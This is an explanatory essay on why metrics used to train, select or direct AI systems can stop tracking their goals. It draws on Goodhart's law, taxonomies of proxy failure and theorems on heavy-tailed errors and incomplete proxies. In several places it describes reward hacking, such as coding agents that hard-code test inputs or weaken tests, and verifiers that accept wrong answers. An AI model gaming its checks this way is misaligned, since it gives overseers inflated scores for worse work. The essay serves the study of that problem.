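# Which features of a task make performance metrics reliable for steering AI systems

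## What does it mean to steer an AI system by a metric?

People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge them largely by numbers. A company that trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, scores the model's answers during training, compares the finished model with others on standard test sets, and watches user ratings after release. Each number, or metric, stands in for something people want but cannot easily count, such as a working program or a satisfied customer. Steering a system by a metric means using the number to change what the system does, rather than only recording it. People do this when they train the system on the metric, choose between systems based on it, use it to decide which version to release, or tell the system to raise it.

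Steering an AI system by a metric works as long as the metric tracks what people want. Sometimes the steering itself causes the metric to stop tracking this, which is much more likely in some tasks than in others.

### Goal, metric and proxy

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a software project with little supervision. For example, it might be given a bug report for an open-source library. The agent writes a change, and a program then runs the project's tests, which call the library with set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If every test passes, the change counts as a success. But the library's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, want a change that fixes the bug on every input, including inputs that no test covers, and that leaves the rest of the library working. They also have to read the code for years afterwards.

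The goal is what the people who set a task want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here the goal is a change that the maintainers would accept. A metric is a number computed from a system's output or behaviour to judge it, such as the share of changes that pass the tests. That share is also a proxy, meaning a metric used in place of a goal that is hard or resource-intensive to measure. Running the tests takes machine time instead of the expert attention that a maintainer's review needs. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the goal it serves.

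Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that any metric is a proxy for what people care about. That is nearly always right outside games, where the rules define winning. But some proxies match the goal much more closely than others, and the coding agent's matches it poorly. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) from such agents and said they would reject roughly half of those that passed the SWE-bench tests.

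Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one change, so the tests may reject a different change that solves the same problem. Any automatic check can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives), and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat these two errors separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Accepted errors are false positives. They are usually more worrying for steering than false negatives, because a system that learns to produce them gets a better score for worse work.

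### Four ways to steer

The most direct use of a metric is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, a rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For language models, the reward long came mainly from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a checking function. The language model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and no reward otherwise.

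A program or model that accepts or rejects answers in this way is called a verifier. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes how a verifier is used in training. The algorithm draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely, and draws the next question. For the coding agent, the question is a bug report and the verifier is the test suite. If three of eight attempted fixes pass, training pushes the agent towards whatever those three had in common, which may be an understanding of the bug or a trick that satisfies the tests.

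Here, "verifiable" means that a program can deliver a verdict, which may be wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) note in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that rewarding answers that pass has improved models' performance on mathematics and coding, but that higher reward reflects progress only where the verifier's verdicts on correctness are reliable.

People can also steer with a metric by using it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to choose between models. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in METR's study, consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects and grades solutions with the projects' tests. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite results on it to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A customer who picks the agent with the higher pass rate changes which agent writes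 the code without changing either agent. A developer who keeps the best of twenty trial versions steers more strongly. The metric doesn't have to be as reliable for this use as for training, since a benchmark that overstates how useful every model is can still rank the models correctly. METR does not claim that people should stop comparing models by benchmark.

After release, companies steer AI systems by deployment measures. A company gives some users the old version of a product and others the new one, then keeps the version with the better numbers. For a coding assistant, the number might be the share of suggested changes that programmers keep. Recommendation systems provide an older and better-known case. Thomas and Uminsky recount that Google used the hours people spent on YouTube as a proxy for how happy they were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says that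 this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching. This is only one former employee's account, but it shows how time spent, though plausible evidence of satisfaction, can rise for other reasons.

Finally, a person can give an agent a metric as its target, for example by telling it to "make the failing tests pass" or "get the page to load in under a second". The model's parameters don't change. Instead, the agent searches for a solution by editing the code, running the tests, reading the failures and trying again. With enough attempts it may fix the bug, but it may instead write a special case for the one input that the test uses or, if it has permission to edit the test files, weaken the test.

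The four uses differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard they push a system towards higher values of the metric. Training usually applies the most, since the algorithm scores attempt after attempt and adjusts the model each time. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, the measure is the target by definition, because textbooks define training as reducing a numerical cost. A developer may also combine uses by training an agent on test results, choosing the best version by test results and then telling that version to make the tests pass. The pass rate is then no longer independent evidence. An audit provides such evidence through a separate and more trustworthy check of a sample of outputs, such as a maintainer carefully reading twenty of the changes.

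### Validity at rest and reliability under steering

Suppose that, over a project's history, maintainers nearly always judged changes that passed the tests to be good and changes that failed to be bad. The pass rate then has validity at rest, meaning that it tracks the goal in outputs that people or systems produce when nobody is optimising for the metric. A metric has the stronger property of reliability under steering if it still tracks the goal after optimisation.

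A metric that was valid before it was used for steering may not stay reliable afterwards, because test results matched maintainers' judgments partly due to the kinds of changes people used to submit. Human contributors mostly tried to understand the bug and fix it, and their changes passed the tests as a by-product. Steering alters the mix of changes, so the same tests are now applied to a set that may contain many changes of a kind that was once rare.

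Moya and colleagues give a compact way to write this down. They assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, *p*<sub>G</sub> the probability that the answer is correct, and *p*<sub>H</sub> the probability that it is an accepted error. Then

*p* = *p*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>.

Average reward equals *p*, so training raises *p* whether the gain comes from correct changes or accepted errors. In an invented example, 100 attempts before training yield 40 correct changes and 4 accepted errors, so 44 pass and about 91% of those are correct. After training, 100 attempts could yield 35 correct changes and 45 accepted errors. The pass rate would almost double, to 80%, but fewer than half of the passing changes would be correct, and the agent would solve fewer bugs than it did before training.

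This pattern is proxy failure: the goal stagnates or falls while the proxy keeps rising. In a trained AI system, where reward rises and performance on the intended task falls, the usual name is reward hacking. It is a possibility and by no means a certainty. Write *q* for the share of accepted answers that are errors. Moya and colleagues show that, in an idealised model of training, correctness falls at any moment when

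*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. If the same training had produced 70 correct changes and 6 accepted errors, the gain would have outweighed the loss, and the rising pass rate would have been good news. Both cases start from the same figures. An error rate of 4 in 44 measures how often ordinary attempts that passed the tests failed to meet the goal. It does not measure how many ways there are to pass the tests without meeting the goal, or how easily a training algorithm will find them.

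Steering by a metric also makes it harder to compare results over time. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, argue that once officials have a reason to over-report or under-report a category of spending, figures from before and after become hard to compare, because any change in the reported number mixes a real change with a change in reporting. The same problem arises when a pass rate rises from 44% to 80% during training. Part of the rise may come from greater skill and part from wrong answers being accepted as correct, and the pass rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

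Some metrics are invalid even before anyone uses them to steer a system, and this problem needs a different remedy from one that steering causes. Thomas and Uminsky retell a study in which researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked high. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, which appear when a patient sees a doctor and gets the right tests, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. This proxy failed without any optimisation, and a careful look at the existing data exposed the flaw, but that method cannot expose a weakness that appears only after steering has changed what the system produces.

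### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Social scientists described the problem before it arose in machine learning. A bibliography of the Reserve Bank of Australia's published research traces the phrase "Goodhart's Law" to a paper on monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the definition of that quantity that had so far moved most steadily with national income. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, calls Britain's experience with the policy it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

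Goodhart looked back on the remark in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, which a blog on central banking reposted in 2018. By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a surge in prices could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. This led to his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. Popular versions of the law omit his further point that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and so may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. An AI developer that advertises its own benchmark scores is in a similar position.

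Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion at about the same time. Campbell's law, as it is now known, states that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He came close to the distinction between a metric at rest and a metric used for steering when he wrote that school test scores may be valuable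 indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose that value when they become the aim of the teaching.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the audit of British universities. Her example was the 2.1, an upper-second-class degree result. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

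Goodhart claimed that a relationship between two quantities tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. Campbell claimed that the more a measure is used, the more it is corrupted, and that the activity being measured suffers too. Strathern's version covers every measure without qualification. Taken literally, it is too strong for AI, since models trained on test results have become better at coding. Goodhart's wording fits training most closely, because the agreement between tests and maintainers is a statistical regularity and training puts pressure on it. Campbell's is the most useful for comparing tasks, because it treats distortion as a matter of degree and so lets us ask how much a given amount of pressure causes.

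### Features of the task

The answer depends partly on task features, which are properties of a task or its setting that exist before anyone chooses a metric, such as how fast results appear. Researchers group these features in different ways, but six are directly relevant to steering.

- Clarity of the goal: whether the people who set the task agree on what a good result is and would recognise one.
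- Completeness of measurement: how much of what they want can show up in the number at all.
- Cost and accuracy of checking: what it takes to find out whether a single output is good, and how often the check is wrong.
- Speed of feedback: how long after the output the result appears.
- Repeatability: whether the system can attempt the same task, or many like it, under the same conditions, so that luck averages out.
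- Separation of the system from its score: whether the system can see, predict or alter the means by which people score it.

A feature can make a task easy to optimise without making the metric measure the right thing. Bug fixing with a test suite is well suited to reinforcement learning because feedback is fast, checks are cheap, and attempts can be repeated as often as the budget allows, but none of this makes the tests more complete. If a developer cuts the suite's running time from an hour to a minute, the same machine can score sixty times as many attempts, but the score still doesn't measure whether a maintainer could read the code.

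## How does a measure that tracks the goal stop tracking it?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a metric equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest-scoring items selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors. Suppose a developer compares twenty equally good versions of a coding agent, each of which would fix half of all bugs in the long run. On a benchmark of 100 bugs, the highest scorer will typically get about 59% by luck alone. Choosing it does no harm, but the developer should still expect it to fix only about half of users' bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable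 with any inexact metric. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think it is also the easiest type of failure to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can correct the estimate downwards. Testing on more bugs also helps. With 10,000 bugs, the highest scorer would get about 51%.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only ever approximate. Suppose a company wants readable programs and scores them by their number of explanatory comments, *x*, because readability in its existing programs rises by about one point per comment. Readability is actually *x* − *x*²/100, but no existing program has more than five comments, so the second term never subtracts more than a quarter of a point and nobody notices it. If an agent writes a program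 with 100 comments, its readability is zero, and with 150 comments it is −75. In other cases the relationship was right in the observed range, but a different one applies outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so its highest readings don't match wind damage the way its lower readings do.

A measure is more likely to stop tracking the goal when a task allows a wide range of outputs and people have seen little of that range. A model that writes programs can produce new kinds of output, unlike one that sorts emails into spam and not spam. Demski and Garrabrant note that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply.

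Noise and unfamiliar ranges can make a metric misleading even when someone only selects among existing items, but causal failure requires an intervention that raises the metric without raising the goal to match. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. In the plainest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, a teacher changes the grades, which alters only the metric. An intervention can also make a correct model wrong. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strongest slows the wind there.

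Causal failure depends on how tight the causal link is between the proxy and the goal. The link is tight when a test gives a sorting program fresh random lists and checks the order of the results, because the program can hardly pass without sorting. If the test always uses the same list, the program can pass by returning a stored answer.

Adversarial failure involves an agent that has its own goals and responds to the choice of metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. An agent can also act before anyone uses the metric to make a selection. Suppose a buyer compares chatbots by user ratings, which reflect both usefulness and friendliness. A supplier who knows this can build recommendations for its own products into its friendliest version,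 so a buyer who picks the highest-rated chatbot also gets those recommendations. The danger depends on whether anything in the task responds to the measure and how much it knows about it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out of its results because the models it studied were not capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy, but said it was "entirely plausible" that later models would be.

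*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents cause failures through the other mechanisms, so the adversarial label identifies who causes a failure more than how it happens. As for the regressional label, the most familiar kind of noise makes a score too optimistic without making the chosen items worse, although some other kinds do make them worse.

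### Pressure on the proxy, and what holds it back

Training can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate cheating, even though a training algorithm has no goals of its own. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. In the paper's account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. The agents may be people, but they don't have to be conscious or even active. In machine learning, the regulator is the training set-up and the agents are the possible strategies, which compete to be the one the model ends up using.

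In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rat population underground seemed unaffected. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered all residents one cent per tail. Soon live rats without tails were running through the city, and some people had started breeding rats for their tails. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged.

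The officials could hardly have rewarded the goal itself. They could not count rats continuously, and even a perfect count would not have shown which resident deserved the money. John and colleagues add that regulators cannot foresee every situation in which they will use a proxy, and that they need a single scale to rank options consistently. Information about the goal can also come too late. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that a journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but that this information does not exist yet.

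According to John and colleagues, there is pressure towards proxy failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and many causal paths lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal. Some actions serve only the goal, some serve both, and some raise only the proxy. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both, but the same reward encourages actions that raise only the proxy, which often take less effort. Agents don't have to look for these actions deliberately, because random variation followed by selection will eventually produce them. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to contain more of these low-effort paths, though they say that researchers have yet to test this rigorously.

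Pressure to raise a proxy doesn't guarantee that it will fail, and the failure is often only partial. In biology, animals cannot fake some signals because the signals have such a direct causal link to the quality they advertise. In other cases the proxy inflates. Agents find ways to raise it and the regulator raises the required level, but the proxy may still indicate who is better. The regulator may also be under pressure. A company that manages its staff by a bad metric can lose ground to competitors, whereas an institution with little to fear can keep a failing proxy for a long time. Competition constrains a developer of coding agents in this way only if customers can tell good code from code that merely passes tests.

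In a commentary published with the article, Peter Nonacs describes a proxy that survives a good deal of cheating. Many harmless species copy the bright colours of poisonous ones, but predators rarely stop heeding the colours, since ignoring a true warning can be extremely harmful. Another commentary discusses heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to make decisions. These also rely on proxies, but feedback does not make them fail, perhaps because the regulator and the agent have the same goal. In some cases, a simpler explanation is that nothing responds to the rule. For example, a hill doesn't become hazier because a walker judges its distance by the haze. Neither explanation is much reason to trust a metric used to train an AI system, because training changes the system's behaviour in response to the metric, and developers cannot assume that the system shares their goal when the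 training is meant to make it pursue that goal.

Tuomas Pernu objects in his commentary that "failure" depends on whose viewpoint one takes. Drug use is a failure for an addict who wants to stop, even though the addict's dopamine system is working as it should. The objection matters for markets and organisms, where it is often unclear who sets the goal, but less so when a developer trains a system for a stated purpose.

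### Two errors of equal size on average

None of this tells us how much of the goal is lost as the pressure increases. A short calculation shows that the answer depends mainly on the largest errors. Write

*M* = *G* + *E*,

where *M* is the metric, *G* the goal and *E* the error. Let the goal follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. Then keep only the items whose metric exceeds a cut-off. A higher cut-off means more optimisation pressure.

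Two metrics can look nearly the same on the usual statistics but behave very differently under selection. In one metric, the error is also standard normal, so nearly every score is somewhat wrong. In the other, the score is exactly right 99 times in 100 and 10 points too high the remaining time. The variance of the error is 1 for the first metric and 0.99 for the second, and both have a correlation of about 0.71 with the goal.

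| Cut-off on the metric | Mean goal with normal error | Mean goal with rare error of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Under mild selection, the metric that is usually right does better than the one with normally distributed error. At a cut-off of 5, the usually right metric is useless, because practically every item that passes is an ordinary one with a wrong score. Only about one item in 3.5 million has a goal value above 5, while one in a hundred has the error. With normally distributed error, an item needs both a high goal value and an error that raises its score to pass, and on average each contributes half of the score.

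### What the theorems assume and show

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The results depend on the tails of the goal's and the error's distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. This happens very quickly in a normal distribution, but in a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a fixed factor. The first five theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and describe what happens as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by the metric.

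- If goal and error are both normal, the correlation between metric and goal among the selected items falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, which has a heavier tail than the normal, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point. The mean goal then stops rising but doesn't fall.
- If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with finite variance, the correlation becomes negative (two theorems cover this case). The mean goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be without any selection.
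- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail decides. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation rises towards 1 and the metric gets better under selection. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation turns negative.

The negative correlation arises because worse items need larger errors to pass, and a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a lot, in proportion to the threshold. Among the items that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. For one such power law, the expected excess is two thirds of the threshold. With a cut-off of 10, an item with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. If it passes, its expected error is 15, so its expected metric is 16. An item with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its expected metric is about 16.7.

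El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed cases. When the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a warning about heavy tails, not a general limit. In one of their examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule would put the danger at the top one in 256, but the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million.

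El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sixth theorem drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. As a result, the mean goal of the selected items falls without limit. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what the user likes, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a metric that underestimates this change. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a feedback loop could produce a rare and very large error.

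For many AI tasks, it is a poor assumption that a metric's error is independent of the goal. For example, a verifier that passes or fails a coding agent's answer can overrate only wrong answers, so its error necessarily depends on whether the answer is correct. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in two specific cases and sort the possible outcomes as follows.

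| Form | What happens as selection on the metric becomes extreme |
|---|---|
| None | The metric stays positively correlated with the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The mean goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

These labels differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who call a failure strong when the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top items. If the goal is evenly spread and the error is independent and follows a power law, the failure is strong by their definition but weak by the table's.

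In the first case, goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. The outcome is benign whatever their correlation, although a positive correlation lowers the mean goal at a given metric value because the error then makes up more of the score. In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error a power law, linked so that large errors go with low goal values. The goal then falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So the outcome depends on which outputs receive the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

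*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) similarly defines reward hacking as a correlation between proxy and goal that holds for a reference system's behaviour but breaks down under optimisation. Developers often try to prevent this by penalising the trained model for behaving differently from the model they started with. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof by Kwa and co-authors that this can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some behaviour always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low penalty and low true reward. For example, a model that very occasionally produces an output with an enormous mistaken reward hardly differs from the original model, yet its average proxy reward is huge. The proof does not show that training will find such behaviour.

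Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that strong failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation. They also argue that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance where a measure will stop tracking the goal. The theorems do not establish that strong failure is the default, because they only show what follows from a given pair of tails. Which tails real tasks have is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which kinds of task have heavy ones.

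### What to look for in a task

When people optimise hard against a metric, rare large scoring errors matter more than frequent small ones. Suppose one essay grader's marks are always a few points off at random, while another grader is nearly always exact but gives full marks to any essay that contains a certain phrase. The second grader is better for ranking five essays that students have already written. The first is much safer for training a model to write essays, because training can make the phrase more common. In the calculation above, the frequency of the error stayed at one in a hundred.

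Developers should therefore consider not only a metric's average accuracy but also how badly the scoring can overrate a single output, and whether the system can produce such outputs. Checking a random sample may not reveal this. If an error affects one item in a hundred, an audit of fifty random items has a 60% chance of missing it, even though nearly every item above the cut-off of 5 would show it.

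## When does optimising an incomplete measure do more harm than good?

A metric can accurately measure everything it covers and still leave out part of the goal, as a test suite leaves out readability. This error is systematic, because the metric leaves out the same thing every time. Whether optimising the metric does harm depends on what happens to the omitted part. Economists and AI researchers have each modelled this, about thirty years apart.

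### What happens to the parts that the metric omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's true utility is a number that rises with each attribute. Since nobody can write down everything they care about, the person gives a robot (any AI system) a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a lower bound, and all of them draw on a fixed supply of resources, so at some point having more of one means having less of another. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

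Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the state would not be final. This holds however much people care about the omitted attribute, because the proxy does not depend on how much they care.

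The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that as the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and that optimising any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss.

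A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the site starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose also that the system shifts the budget evenly from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
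| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy from 2 to 10 increases true utility throughout, but raising it from 14 to 14.14, a gain of 1%, lowers true utility by almost two points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this by the sensitivity of each attribute, which is roughly how much utility people gain when a little more of the budget goes to it. Revenue is seven times as sensitive as well-being at the start, and the two are equally sensitive at 5 each. After that, the budget would do more good if it went to the attributes that the proxy omits. They also prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility in some neighbourhood of the starting point, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources. An incomplete metric can therefore be a good guide while it covers what people most lack, but become a bad one once optimising it has made the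 omitted attributes the more pressing need.

A second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given value, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth, whose criticism follows, calls this condition Compactness. Loosely, it says that for every level of utility, if we ignore the lower bounds and keep changing a state in any one direction, the state eventually becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level.

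### When the final state is worse than the starting point

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that Compactness is the wrong test of when optimisation does harm. He uses a smaller example with two attributes, which might be happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget is

2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20.

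Suppose true utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the two attributes, neither of which can fall below zero, must satisfy 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. Maximising the proxy drives *y* to zero and raises *x* to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

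How far the optimisation goes matters as much as where it starts. At (3, 3), only 16 of the 20 units are in use. If the optimiser uses the spare units first, *x* can rise to about 3.58 while *y* stays at 3, which raises utility to 6.58, very close to the maximum. After that, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*. At (4, 2), utility is back to its starting value of 6. All the net harm comes from the last quarter of a point of *x*, which lowers *y* by two points.

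Compactness is too weak to separate the harmful case from the helpful one, because it holds for both starting points. The second theorem guarantees a loss only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below zero. Neth argues that Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every state that meets the resource constraint is at least as good as that limit, and without the lower bounds on the attributes these states go on forever in some directions. Yet *x* + *y* can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The optimiser still does the same damage from (3, 3), although Compactness no longer holds.

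He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach any of these states, though it may still improve on the present one. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because no feasible state with *y* = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

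Actual Balance is the more useful of the two for judging a task, because it only requires people to compare states, not to put a number on their value. For the coding agent, one can ask whether the maintainers would rather keep their project as it is, bugs included, than have a version that passes every test but that nobody can read. They surely would for a library with years of work ahead of it, but not for a script that someone runs once and deletes, so leaving readability out of the measure is harmless for the script. It also helps to know how much worse the omitted quality can get. An agent that can only propose short changes to one file can't make a project very unreadable, but one with permission to rewrite the whole project can.

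Optimising an incomplete metric can even lead to the best possible state. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the proxy is *y*. With a floor of zero, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), which has a utility of 10, the highest feasible. The proxy omits *x*, which people value, but each unit of the budget adds twice as much utility when spent on *y*.

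When omissions do matter, Neth's comparison implies that a complete measure is worth having if finding and maximising the true utility costs less than the ideal proxy loss. This loss is the gap between the best state and the state that the proxy leads to. In the example with happiness and beauty, it is about 2.4.

The first theorem also covers metrics that contain nothing people want for its own sake. Suppose people care only about *x* but use *y* as the proxy because the two tended to go together. The proof requires only that the proxy rises with *y* and that both attributes draw on the same budget, so *x* still ends at its minimum. A correlation can therefore also disappear under optimisation because two things that usually occur together may compete for the budget once someone strongly optimises one of them.

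A metric that includes everything that matters can still fail if it also gives credit for something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either reach a goal with a large reward or stay at an intermediate step that is only a means to it. If the agent goes to the goal, it must wait a very long time before it can collect the reward again. If the proxy reward for being at the intermediate step is even a twentieth of the goal's reward, an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there forever. Similarly, a small bonus for every test that a coding agent writes could lead it to write tests and fix nothing.

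These results describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. Neth acknowledges this limit, and adds that his model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Developers stop training long before a proxy reaches its highest possible value, so a real system may never come close to the point where optimisation becomes harmful. Neth still thinks AI is particularly concerning, because developers optimise heavily and deploy the resulting systems very widely.

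The theorem also assumes that all attributes compete for the same budget, which may not always hold. A model that is still learning to program may get better at passing tests and writing clear code at once, like the optimiser at (3, 3) with units to spare. The theorem applies once such gains run out, and it does not show how to tell when that has happened.

### Paying for one task out of several

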